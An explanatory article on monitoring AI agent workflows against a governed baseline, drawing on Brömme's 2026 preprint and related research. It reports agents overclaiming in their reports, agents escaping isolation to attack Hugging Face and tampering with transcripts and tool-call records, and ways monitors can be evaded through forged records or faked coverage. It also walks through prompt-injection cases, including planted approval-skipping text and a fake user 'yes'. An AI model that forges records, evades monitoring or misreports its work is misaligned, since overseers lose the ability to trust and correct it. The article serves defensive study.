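# Runtime intrusion detection for AI agent workflows: comparing observed behaviour with a governed baseline

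## Background on agent workflows and intrusion detection

Runtime intrusion detection for AI agent workflows means watching a task as AI agents carry it out and comparing their steps with a written statement of what must happen and what is allowed. Intrusion detection is an established branch of computer security, with standard methods and a US government handbook from 2007. Agent workflows are new, and so is nearly everything written about monitoring them. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply intrusion detection to agent workflows. It is a single-author preprint that sets out a design and reports no experiments.

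### What an agent workflow is

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. The software gives the model a task, a list of tools (such as a search engine or a payment system) and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names a tool and its inputs, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. For longer tasks, the model usually writes a plan first. It may also delegate part of the task to a second agent with its own instructions and tools. At some points the software pauses the loop until a person approves the next action.

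An agent workflow is one bounded task that agents, people, tools and outside systems carry out through observable steps. Brömme calls this an "agentic process". One execution of a workflow is a run, and the ordered list of events recorded from a run is its trace. The steps must be observable because the monitor works from messages, tool calls and approvals, and does not try to reconstruct the model's hidden reasoning.

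*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) analyses 371 cases of a coffee-ordering workflow running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. An Order Agent delegated work to an Inventory Agent 191 times and to a Customer Service Agent 66 times, and the Inventory Agent handed over to a Barista Agent 180 times. The average case involved 2.3 agents and took under two minutes. Comparing the traces with the workflow's specification revealed deviations. The Order Agent left out the step that calculates the total. The Barista Agent skipped its estimate of the preparation time and then remade an item, which the specification did not provide for at that point.

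An agent can skip steps without an attacker, as this case shows, so a monitor cannot treat every skipped step as an attack. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so the case is a poor guide to how often agents skip steps today.

### How permitted steps add up to a breach

Most of the controls that organisations now put around agents, such as message filters and permission checks on tool calls, examine one step at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) points out that many of the rules organisations hold apply to several steps taken together. For example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on any one purchase without approval, and up to $250 a day. If it makes three purchases of $90, each passes the $100 check, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A check on single purchases cannot catch this, however accurate it is, because it keeps no running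 total.

In their insurance example, a manager must review any account with more than $250,000 of losses over the past five years. The first document lists $210,000, so the agent applying the rule correctly passes the account, which goes down the automatic route. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the agent that reads it has no rule to apply. No step repeats the check, and the quote goes out without a manager having seen it.

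Kurady and colleagues grant that running the check last solves the problem for one quantity, but say that this fails to generalise to workflows in which several quantities become final at different steps. Their objection is partly a matter of definition. A check just before the quote goes out would work if it had access to everything earlier, but they would count that as a check over the whole trace, which is what they advocate.

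These examples are constructed, and most of the paper's authors work at the company runctrl.ai. The paper doesn't report how often such breaches happen in practice, but its logical point holds without that figure, because nobody can check a rule about a sum by looking at only one of its terms. Attackers can also exploit this gap. Kurady and colleagues cite work by Ahad and colleagues in which each subtask of a plan could pass several safety classifiers while the plan as a whole broke the security rules.

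### Prompt injection

Attackers can also steer an agent from outside with little effort by placing instructions in content that its language model will process. This is called prompt injection. The model may follow the injected instructions as if they were legitimate because it receives its real instructions and the documents it is working on as the same kind of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

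*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the model but plants instructions where the model is likely to retrieve them. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one case, text on a web page that was invisible to the human reader affected the chatbot reading the same page.

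The delivery routes they listed include emails that an assistant processes automatically, text that a user copies from a website and pastes in, and a short injection that only makes the model fetch a longer one. The harms they catalogued range from data theft and fraud to injected prompts that spread from user to user like a computer worm. They also compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing untrusted code. Of their points, this comparison matters most for workflows, because an agent with tools can act on what it reads.

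The products in those demonstrations are now outdated, as is the accompanying remark that effective mitigations were lacking. *ATrust* (2026) surveys defences proposed since. Some, such as IsolateGPT and CaMeL, change the system around the model by isolating components or by keeping untrusted data apart from the user's request. Others, such as SecAlign, train the model to tell instructions from data. All of them aim to stop an injected instruction from taking effect. A workflow monitor is meant to detect when the steps that follow leave the authorised path, whether or not anyone spotted the injected text.

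### The three classical methods of detection

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference on intrusion detection. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but never finalised it and later retired the draft, so the 2007 guide has not been replaced.

Scarfone and Mell define intrusion detection as monitoring events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. An incident is a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of security policy or standard practice. Many incidents are accidental, such as when someone mistypes a computer's address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. A detection system reports possible incidents, and a prevention system also tries to stop them. No detector is fully accurate, and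 adjusting one to miss fewer attacks usually produces more false alarms.

The simplest method compares events with signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known attacks. A signature might be an email attachment named "freepics.exe", a filename used by a known piece of malware. That signature no longer matches if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signature matching also checks each event without reference to earlier ones. Scarfone and Mell note that it therefore misses attacks made up of several events when none of them looks like an attack by itself, which is the difficulty with the three purchases.

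Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity during a training period and flags whatever departs from it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes an early and influential version from 1996, in which Forrest and colleagues modelled a program's normal behaviour as short sequences of its requests to the operating system. Anomaly detection can catch previously unseen attacks, but it also raises alarms over rare legitimate activity, such as a large monthly file transfer that fell outside the training period. If the profile keeps updating itself, an attacker who increases the bad activity slowly enough can get it accepted as normal. Experience with agents is limited here too, since the public test collections that grew out of this work contain no language-model agents.

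The third method replaces the learned profile with a specification, which is a human-written description of the system's legitimate behaviour. Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002), in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a gateway, the machine that connects an office network to the internet. When a packet arrives for a computer inside the office, the gateway should pass it on. The specification is a small state machine that moves from "start" to "packet received", then to "done" when the gateway relays the packet or 60 seconds pass without a relay. Because the specification covers all legitimate behaviour, including behaviour that has not happened yet, it avoids the false alarms that rare but legitimate behaviour causes. The drawback is the work of writing it, and cutting that work short leads to missed attacks.

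Sekar and colleagues then combined the specification with statistics. For instance, a sudden rise in timeouts may mean that someone is probing addresses that do not exist. On a 1999 test dataset, their system detected every attack within its scope and raised an average of 5.5 false alarms a day, though they acknowledged that others had questioned how realistic the data were.

NIST's version of the third method, stateful protocol analysis, works similarly, using ready-made profiles of how standard protocols should behave. Scarfone and Mell give the example of file transfer, where only a few commands are appropriate before a user logs in, but several dozen are appropriate afterwards. A command that is harmless after login can therefore be suspicious before it.

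Monitoring an agent workflow against a governed baseline belongs to this third family, where Brömme also places it, closest to "specification- and state-aware monitoring". An agent workflow has much more state to track than the file-transfer case, where the monitor only needs to know whether the user has logged in. Whether an agent's tool call is legitimate can depend on who delegated the task and with what authority, whether a person approved this particular action, and which version of the policy applies to the run. All of these can change during the run. The specification is also harder to obtain. Sekar and colleagues could start from published protocol standards, but no such standard defines when a given company's agents need a manager's approval, so the company has to write that rule and keep it up to date.

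### The running example

One workflow serves as the example throughout. Brömme gives its expected sequence in six steps:

External document → policy check → risk assessment → human approval → privileged tool call → verification

A privileged tool call uses powers that ordinary steps lack. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), an earlier paper on keeping tamper-evident records of agents' actions, describes a similar workflow more concretely. One agent finds a suspicious setting in a company's cloud systems, a second assesses the risk and recommends a fix, a human analyst approves it, a third agent makes the change through the cloud provider's interface, and a fourth checks the result.

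Suppose the external document contains a passage that looks like an instruction to skip the approval. Agent A reads the document and sends a message to Agent B. Later, a privileged tool call appears in the trace, but the monitor has no record of an approval. Agent A's work includes reading documents, the two agents are allowed to talk to each other, and the calling agent may have technical permission to make the tool call, so the problem is the sequence of actions rather than any single one.

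The classical methods would each handle this case differently. A signature could catch the passage in the document if someone had already written one for that wording, but a paraphrase would get past it. An anomaly detector trained on earlier runs would probably flag a privileged call made without prior approval if approval had nearly always come first in those runs. If agents had been skipping approvals for weeks, the skip would look normal. A specification explicitly requires approval before the call, so even the first call without it would be a violation.

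However, a missing record does not establish what happened. The analyst may have approved the change by telephone, or Agent B may have skipped the step for no good reason, as the Barista Agent did. Brömme therefore gives each expected event one of four states once it is due (Observed, Unobserved, Violated or Unknown), depending partly on whether the monitor could have recorded it.

### Brömme's proposal

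The intrusion-detection preprint is the third paper in a series that Arslan Brömme, an independent researcher, released within a few weeks. The black-box paper came first. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) then introduced the evidence claim, a statement of one limited property that a record supports. The third paper is a draft dated 10 September 2026, is labelled as work in progress and has not been peer reviewed. Brömme discloses using two AI models for drafting, critical review and source checking, and takes responsibility for the result. Searches in early October 2026 found no later version, published reply or implementation.

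Brömme asks how to use evidence to detect security-relevant deviations in a running workflow without treating odd behaviour as proof of malice. The paper's claimed contribution is a layer on top of existing detectors that takes their output as one kind of evidence among others and reports what the evidence supports. Brömme disclaims any new anomaly detector, temporal logic or enforcement method.

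The design has five functions, which are easiest to follow on the running example:

1. Sensors record the arrival of the document, the message between the agents and the tool call. Some sensors sit outside the agents, for instance at the gateway through which tool calls pass.
2. Evidence processing authenticates those records, converts them to a common form and notes where each came from.
3. The baseline registry supplies the version of the rules in force for this run, including the rule that an approval must precede the call.
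4. Matching compares the observations with whichever rules are due at that moment. Before the risk assessment has finished, for instance, a missing approval is no deviation.
5. The finding function writes a report of the deviation together with its evidence, assumptions and limits.

The report goes to a security team, an auditor or a separate system that has the authority to block actions, and the monitor does not block actions itself.

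The threat model lists the attacks the design is meant to handle. These can come from a compromised or misdirected agent, hostile outside content, a malicious agent elsewhere in the workflow, a compromised tool, or a person who misuses privileged access. An attacker may also manipulate some of the monitor's own components, including by planting text for the monitor to read.

The design assumes that no single attacker controls both every relevant source of observations and the path by which the baseline is defined. Brömme says that it offers no meaningful assurance otherwise. Read literally, this condition is too weak, because it allows an attacker to control every source as long as they cannot change the baseline. Such an attacker could forge a matching record for every rule, including the missing approval, and it is hard to see how the monitor would then detect the attack. Brömme acknowledges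 among the paper's limitations that plausible forged records may evade detection. A more useful condition would be that, for each step that matters, at least one source is outside the attacker's control.

An incident in 2026 suggests that this requirement is hard to meet. During internal security evaluations at OpenAI, agents got around their isolation controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme cites the incident as the motive for the black-box paper, drawing on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The investigators reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They also documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions, and a few successful demonstrations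 of faked tool calls. A monitor that used only those transcripts would have relied on records that the agents had some ability to forge.

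## From logged events to evidence

Suppose the analyst in the running example approves the change with a click at 15:55. The monitor receives only the data that some software wrote about the click, so its conclusions can be no more reliable than that software and the protection around it. Brömme therefore separates four things. The event is the analyst's decision. The record is what the approval software stored about that decision. The observation is the version of the record that the monitor uses after checking it and converting it to a common format. The evidence claim states one limited property that the record supports, for example that someone recorded an approval using this analyst's key.

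### One approval, step by step

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* contains a sample record of such an approval, numbered ae-0042. In it, human-analyst-01 gives approval to remediation-agent-02 under version 1.3 of policy AI-GOV-07. The record also holds the time, links to an earlier discussion among agents and to a tool call, two digests (short codes computed from data), three signatures and a reference to an external timestamp.

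To use the record, the monitor turns it into an observation with seven fields:

o = (type, actor, object, time or sequence, source, policy version, evidence reference)

| Field | Value for ae-0042 |
|---|---|
| Type | Human approval |
| Actor | human-analyst-01 |
| Object | remediation-agent-02 |
| Time or sequence | 6 September 2026, 15:55 UTC; follows the record whose digest it contains |
| Source | Missing from the record |
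| Policy version | AI-GOV-07, version 1.3 |
| Evidence reference | ae-0042, with its digest and timestamp batch |

Brömme does not fill in the seven fields for this record, but filling them in exposes two gaps. One is that the record doesn't include the source that captured it, so the monitor has to add that itself, for instance from the connection on which the record arrived. The source matters because the same words are more trustworthy from the approval service than from the agent that wanted the approval.

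The object is also a problem, because it names an agent and the monitor has to identify the action the analyst approved. The link to tool-call-017 may be meant to identify that action, but then the approval record contains the identifier of a call that should not have happened yet. The software may reserve the identifier when the agent asks for permission, or it may complete the record after the call; the paper doesn't specify which. If the record is completed after the call, it would be poor evidence that the approval came first, as the rule requires.

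The evidence claim has six parts, and the paper supplies a value for each. The *event* is ae-0042. The *property* is only that there is evidence of a recorded approval. The *mechanism* is the signed record, its reference to the previous record and its anchored hash, which the next few paragraphs explain. The *assumptions* are that the approver's key was valid, that the capture path was active, and that the analyst's role record and the right version of the policy are available. The *limitation* is that none of this establishes that the approval was actually authorised, wise or legally sufficient. The *threat scope* is later denial or alteration of the approval.

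The threat scope matters because it defines which threats the claim covers. This claim helps if the analyst later denies having approved the change or if someone edits the record, but not if a thief used the analyst's key at 15:55. Brömme concedes that the six parts are only a notation so far, with no rules for combining claims or grading how well a record supports them.

### What each mechanism supports

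A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. If the digest of the stored approval matches the one computed in September, the record has not changed since. Every system must write the record in the same way, because two programs could store the same fields in a different order and get different digests, making an unaltered record look altered. Brömme therefore puts each record into a canonical form, with fixed rules for the order of fields, character encoding and timestamps, before hashing it.

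A digital signature is evidence that someone with the analyst's secret key signed these exact contents, provided that the company can reliably match keys to people and keep the keys safe. It does not show that the analyst read the request or had the authority to approve it. The analyst's role might not cover production systems, or a temporary delegation might have expired that morning. The signature would still verify in either case, so the monitor has to check role, scope and expiry against separate records.

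A system can order records by numbering them or by including in each one the digest of the one before, as ae-0042 does. If someone later removes the preceding record, the link breaks and the gap shows. But an event that never reached the component that assigns the numbers leaves no gap. The order is also only declared, and doesn't show that one step caused the next or that nothing else was happening in parallel.

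To anchor a record externally, the company publishes the digest somewhere outside its control, such as a public blockchain, a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is a public list that accepts additions but no changes. The anchor shows that the record existed no later than when the digest was published. It doesn't confirm the recorded time of 15:55, which comes from a local clock. Between the event and the publication, someone who controls the system can also write a false record and have it anchored like any other.

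Anchor times are still useful when an attacker steals a signing key. The thief can put any date on a forged record, so *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes judging entries signed with a stolen key by when the public log accepted them. Verifiers reject every such entry logged after the key was revoked, whatever the entry's own date. They still accept forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation.

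The last mechanism is the tool gateway's log. An entry is evidence that a particular call went through the gateway, but not that every call did.

*An intact record may be false.* Its truth needs a separate check, and only integrity checks come close to certainty. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a checker on records that link an agent's answers to cited sources, altering each of 16 valid records in ten ways. Nine of the alterations damaged the record, for example by reordering events or changing a quotation, and the checker rejected all 144 of the resulting records. The tenth left the record intact but gave it a claim that the source did not support. The checker accepted all 16 of these by design, because its test of support required only that half of the claim's words appear in the source. A stricter test did much better on a separate set of 384 pairs, but it still wrongly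 accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims.

Hu and colleagues also moved genuine pieces from one record into another. This matters more for approvals, because an attacker could place a real approval for a small change next to a large one. When the system stored the citation and the execution log separately, its checks caught only 18% of the transplanted claims. Giving both the same run number raised this to 23%, and a single digest covering the claim, the source and the log raised it to 99%. In ae-0042, the approval's digest should therefore cover the exact parameters of the tool call. The sample record has a field for the digest of an "artifact", but Brömme doesn't specify what the artifact is.

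A log may look complete but lack an event. In Figuera's example, a public log holds twenty matching entries but returns only ten when the owner asks for them, and all ten pass every check. The owner could download and search the whole log, or query several independent logs, but both take more work and neither recovers an event that nobody logged. A monitor needs an independent list of what should have happened to detect an unlogged event.

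### Sources that fail in different ways

The agent's own report is the easiest source of evidence to obtain, but a poor one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with their recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not touched every file, even though a single line from a file was enough to count. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either falsely claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. The comparison doesn't require inferring what the agent intended. However, a language model classified the wording of the reports, so the second figure is less certain than the first.

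These rates come from file reviews and may not apply to approvals. But they are reason enough not to accept an agent's own report that it obtained an approval it needed.

Reports also leave out a great deal when nothing has gone wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. Summaries are supposed to be short, but this means a monitor can't reconstruct a run from one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how many of the reports' claims were false, because their automated judge agreed with a human coder on only 55 of 99 claims.

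The software that runs the agent can keep a better record, since it makes the tool calls and the agent doesn't write the entries. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme in which this software issues one signed receipt for every call. Comparing the agent's account with the receipts shows which calls it made up and which it left out. Figuera objects that the operator controls this software, so an attacker who takes over the operator's systems can issue false receipts. That is right, but the scheme still catches an agent that only misreports its work, which is probably the more common problem.

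A gateway outside the agent's software is harder for the agent to interfere with, but it misses any call that takes another route. It also records only the messages that pass through it, which may not match what happened on the receiving system. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to an online shop. The network sent back a forged success message, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order status. A gateway logging that message would also have recorded success, and only the shop's own order record could have shown that something was wrong.

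Receipts from the outside system are useful because neither the agent nor its operator can forge them. In Figuera's design, called Sello, the service that receives the agent's call signs a receipt with its own key, which the agent and operator don't have. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Services can still collude with the operator, and an agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts. A more basic problem, which Figuera acknowledges, is that no services had adopted the scheme and they have little reason to.

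Even with full adoption, Sello would help less with the approval than with the call. The cloud provider could sign a receipt for the configuration change, but the provider did not observe the analyst's approval. A company that runs its own approval software therefore has no outside source of evidence for the approval unless it arranges one.

Brömme warns that two logs may not be independent. If both run on one server, a full disk can stop both, an attacker with a stolen administrator password can falsify both, and a wrong clock would shift both by the same amount. Brömme would have the monitor record several properties of each source separately, including whether it is operationally separate, whether an outside party controls it and whether it authenticates its records. Agreement between sources is most informative when they don't share a way of failing. The monitor also needs a rule, fixed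 in advance, for which source to accept when they disagree.

The monitor must also check whether each source was working during the relevant interval. Brömme calls this source health, meaning that the source was operational and reliable enough to capture events, with no known outages, gaps or unresolved faults. If the approval log was down from 15:50 to 16:00, the lack of a record at 15:55 is very weak evidence that no approval was given, even if the log has worked well since. Source health does not show that a record's content is true, because a healthy source will also accurately record a false statement.

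The word "known" weakens this definition. If an attacker stops a sensor from capturing approvals but leaves its status signal running, there is no known outage. Brömme lists faked coverage among the possible attacks and proposes watching the capture path itself for gaps and signs of bypass, but only in general terms.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) documents the transcript tampering in the Hugging Face incident. The tampering is the clearest practical case for keeping some records outside any environment that the agents can change. External anchoring would have been a partial remedy because, as Brömme notes, it protects records that the system captured and anchored before the tampering, but not records that were false from the start.

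### Proving an execution

Rhodes and Kang's more ambitious approach, in *Proof of Execution* (2026), is to have a program check a finished run and return valid or invalid. A run consists of a contract, a signed stream of events and a replay context. The contract fixes what the agent may do, for whom and when. The replay context holds whatever is needed to rerun the steps, such as software versions and tool responses.

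The design splits the work among four components. A planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision. A third component, the effector, carries out allowed actions and is the only one with the credentials to change anything. A recorder signs each event and links it to the one before. After confirming that the data are well formed, the checking program tests five conditions:

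1. The run began with a signed permission under a contract that was in force.
2. Every action with an effect had its own permission from the gateway, within the permitted scope.
3. Nothing that followed from a denied request had an effect.
4. The signatures and the links between events are intact.
5. The recorded inputs match the replay context.

Rhodes and Kang then put a limit on how often a run could pass this check and still have broken one of the guarantees behind it:

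P(passes but breaks a guarantee) ≤ negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term is the probability of breaking the signatures or the hash function, which becomes negligible as the security parameter λ increases. The other terms cover operational failures in which an effect goes unrecorded (ε_tc), a step uses an undeclared input (ε_dep), or the recorder's clock runs backwards (ε_clock). The bound assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

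Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three ε terms, so a company can't use the formula to work out how far to trust a valid result. The formula is still useful because it separates what cryptography settles from what depends on good administration. They also show how to shrink the most important term. If only the effector can make changes, and it must get the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each one, then every change has a record, but this argument fails if even one credential leaks.

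They ran 10,000 trials of each attack, and the checker rejected every run in which they had bypassed the gateway or tampered with the events. They say this confirms the mechanism but does not measure security, because the attacks broke exactly the conditions that the checker tests.

None of the five conditions requires human approval, so in the running example the company would have to write that requirement into the gateway's policy. If it forgot, a run without approval would pass as valid. A run under a contract that permits something harmful would also pass.

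The larger difference from Brömme's approach appears when the event stream is incomplete. Suppose that an agent uses a leaked credential to change the cloud settings directly. The event stream doesn't include the change, so the checker may well return "valid". Brömme's evidence claims depend on much the same assumptions as the checker's result, but the claims include those assumptions, and once a gap is known, the monitor can mark the affected steps as Unknown. A yes-or-no certificate is easier to act on, but an answer that allows for Unknown seems better for a company that can't be sure it sees everything, which must be most companies.

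### What the evidence costs

Computing time is the smallest of the burdens. The prototype built by Rhodes and Kang added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution, an overhead of 66% for a single very short call but only 4% for a batch of 50 run in parallel. In Figuera's test on a laptop, creating a Sello receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to a public log. Rerunning an execution to check it takes far longer. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a rerun took 16.88 seconds, while the integrity check took less than half a millisecond.

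Storage needs depend on what the company keeps. A Sello receipt is only 467 bytes because it refers to inputs and outputs by their digests alone. Rhodes and Kang estimate that a typical run of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, or roughly 330 megabytes for 10,000 runs a day kept for 30 days. That excludes the documents and tool responses needed for replay, which they say could multiply the total by 10 to 100 for agents that read long texts. The total would then be about 3 to 33 gigabytes, which would still cost most companies very little to store.

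Privacy is harder to protect, because replay requires the prompts, documents and personal data that a company has most reason to keep private. Brömme proposes keeping that material in the company's own controlled storage and publishing only digests. Published records can still reveal some information. A Sello receipt, for example, hides its contents but shows which service signed it and includes a visible reference that links all the receipts issued under one authorisation.

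Brömme suggests anchoring approvals and privileged calls individually or immediately, and grouping routine messages into batches, each anchored with a single digest. Batches cost less and reveal less, but they record the time less precisely and leave more time for tampering before publication. Brömme gives no figures for these differences.

An investigator may need the approval request months later, while privacy rules may require the company to delete it sooner. Once the request is deleted, the published digest remains, but nobody can use it to find out what the analyst approved. The company therefore has to decide in advance how long to keep each kind of original record and who may read it.

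## The expectation baseline and who may change it

The monitor checks whether the company allowed what happened in a run by comparing the run's record with the baseline, the set of expectations in force for that run. The record alone cannot show this, even if it is complete and accurate. The result depends on how precise those expectations are and who can change them.

### One rule, written out

Brömme writes an expectation as nine fields:

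e = (type, actor, object, trigger, precedence, deadline, cardinality, source requirement, policy version)

The type, actor and object correspond to the same fields in an observation, so the monitor can compare them. The trigger is the event that makes the rule apply. Precedence specifies what must come before or after, the deadline is the latest acceptable time, and cardinality is the number of matching events the rule requires. The source requirement specifies which kinds of source count, and the policy version identifies the edition of the policy that the rule belongs to.

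Brömme leaves these fields empty for the six-step example. For the approval step, using the sample policy AI-GOV-07, they might read:

| Field | Approval rule |
|---|---|
| Type | Human approval |
| Actor | An analyst whose role covers production cloud systems and who did not request the change |
| Object | The exact tool call, identified by a digest of its parameters |
| Trigger | An agent requests a privileged tool call |
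| Precedence | After the risk assessment of the same change, before the call runs |
| Deadline | The moment the gateway releases the call |
| Cardinality | Exactly one |
| Source requirement | A signed record from the approval service |
| Policy version | AI-GOV-07, version 1.3 |

If the request for the call triggers the approval rule, the rule can detect a missing approval even when the agent also skipped the risk assessment, which is the step before approval. A rule triggered by the end of the assessment would miss this case because the assessment would never finish.

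*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests its monitor on an attack that shows why the source requirement matters. The researchers asked Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs several agents, to open a text file and process its content. The file contained a script and a made-up conversation in which a user answered "yes" when asked whether running it was safe. The orchestrator passed the script on, and another agent ran it and uploaded a file from the user's machine to an outside server. Under the rule above, that "yes" would not count as approval because it did not come from the approval service.

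The approval rule covers only one step. The company also needs a rule that the privileged call may not run before the approval, since Brömme treats a missing approval and a call made out of order as separate deviations. Other rules would describe permitted relations, such as which agents may contact which tools.

The nine fields don't cover the rule's scope, the conditions under which it applies, or its exceptions, such as an emergency in which an engineer may act first and get approval afterwards. Those belong to the surrounding policy. The fields also have no obvious place for how long an approval remains valid, so if an analyst approves a change on Monday and the agent makes it on Friday, the change complies with the rule as written.

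Brömme calls the tuple an interface and leaves the implementation open. A company could use a state machine, a policy table, rules in the tool gateway, or temporal logic, which is a formal notation for statements about order and time.

### From a policy sentence to a testable rule

Brömme expects companies to derive their rules from documents they already use. These include their own security policies, management standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the German IT-Grundschutz, and control catalogues such as NIST's SP 800-53 and the CIS Controls. A catalogue has to suit thousands of organisations, so it can't name one company's approvers or tools.

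Internal policies are often no more precise. For example, no program can test "Significant changes to production systems require appropriate approval" until someone decides which changes are significant, which systems count as production, whose approval is appropriate and whether it must come before the change. Each answer fills one of the nine fields. The people who wrote the sentence may never have agreed on the answers, in which case whoever translates the sentence into those fields is making policy. A language model can draft the translation, but the policy's owner has to accept it.

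Some rules need less work. The insurer's rule in Kurady and colleagues' example already contains a quantity (losses), a threshold (above $250,000) and a period (five years), so the company would only have to define what counts as a manager's review.

He and colleagues also studied an email assistant with a vague rule that an attacker could exploit. Its instructions told one agent to answer low-priority emails briefly and "forward email if necessary". The attacker sent an email containing a malicious link and asked the assistant to forward it to a third person, and the agent did so. This is hard to call a deviation from the instruction, because the email itself made forwarding look necessary. A testable rule might allow forwarding only to addresses the user had approved.

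A rule about the order of steps would not have helped here, because the attack followed the same path through the system as an ordinary automatic reply. He and colleagues also checked the message content and the recipient's address.

Replacing "appropriate" with a precise, fixed rule removes room for judgement, so the monitor will sometimes report a sensible action that nobody foresaw. Brömme counts such reports, where the finding is valid but the baseline was incomplete, among the expected false positives. The monitor also makes the opposite error when it misses harmful actions that no rule covers.

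### How a rule changes

Companies have to change their rules when they give agents new tools or find gaps. Brömme proposes that every change pass through five stages and that each rule carry an owner, a version, an effective period, a record of who authorised it, a digest of its text and a link to the rule it replaces. The paper only names the stages. If the company decided that privileged changes need two approvals instead of one, they might work like this:

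1. **Propose.** The security team drafts version 1.4 of AI-GOV-07. The monitor does not use it yet.
2. **Authorise.** The policy's owner signs the draft, and the registry stores the signature with a digest of the text. Neither the agents nor the monitor can take this step.
3. **Activate.** Version 1.4 takes effect at a stated time, say 16:00 on 6 September.
4. **Supersede.** The registry links version 1.4 to version 1.3 and ends the effective period of version 1.3 at the same moment.
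5. **Retain.** Version 1.3 stays in the registry, so an auditor can check a finding about an August run against the rule that applied in August.

Each change leaves its own evidence records, which the company can anchor externally like any others.

This procedure protects a policy's history but not its quality. As Brömme points out, a company can correctly record and anchor a malicious policy. Suppose a manager with the right authority is working with an attacker and signs a version 1.5 that exempts remediation-agent-02 from approval. The signature and digest are valid. When the agent changes the cloud settings without approval, the monitor finds no deviation because the new baseline allows the change. An honest drafting mistake would have the same effect.

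For high-impact changes, Brömme suggests separate keys, authorisation by several people or an independent review. The first two make it harder for one person to make a harmful change. Only a review is likely to catch an honest mistake, and only if the reviewer works out what the new rule permits. If these controls fail, investigators can still find out who signed the change.

### A policy that changes during a run

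Changing a rule is hardest when runs are under way. Suppose a run starts at 15:40 under version 1.3, which requires one approval. The analyst gives that approval at 15:55. Version 1.4, which requires two, takes effect at 16:00, and the agent makes the privileged call at 16:10 with only one.

Under Brömme's principle, the monitor judges each part of a run by the baseline version in force at the time, so a later rule cannot turn an earlier, compliant step into a deviation. A call made at 15:58 therefore needed only one approval. How to judge the call at 16:10 is less clear, because the rule connects two events, one before the change and one after it.

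Brömme therefore wants the policy to specify which version applies to runs already under way, or the company to record an authorised transition. There are two obvious choices:

- The company applies version 1.4 only to runs that start after 16:00. The monitor keeps using version 1.3 for this run, and the call complies.
- The company moves every run to version 1.4 at 16:00 and records the transition. The 15:55 approval still counts as the first of two, but the call needs a second. The monitor reports a deviation at 16:10 and has no complaint about anything earlier.

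The first choice avoids disrupting work in progress. But if the company introduced version 1.4 because someone had stolen an analyst's key, an attacker could keep an old run open and go on using single approvals. The second choice looks safer whenever a company tightens a rule for security reasons. If the company chooses neither, two correctly built monitors could give opposite results for the same trace.

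The same principle applies when a company loosens a rule. If managers make an emergency change at 16:30 that permits such calls with one approval, the deviation at 16:10 stays on record. Otherwise, anyone who could change the policy could also clear past violations.

### Baselines learned from past runs

All of this assumes that someone can write the rules down. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraceAegis* that trying to write a comprehensive set by hand takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps. Their system instead learns its rules from gateway logs of normal runs.

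One of TraceAegis's test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, requests recommended departments, then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might go to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so storing whole sequences would make harmless variations look new. TraceAegis therefore assigns each tool a level, based on the earliest position at which it appears in any normal trace, and adjusts the levels until they agree across traces, which puts both departments on the same level. It then splits each trace into short units, such as keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics.

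A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks whether the units in a new trace have appeared before, and then whether their conditions hold. An agent that sends someone with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check and should fail the second.

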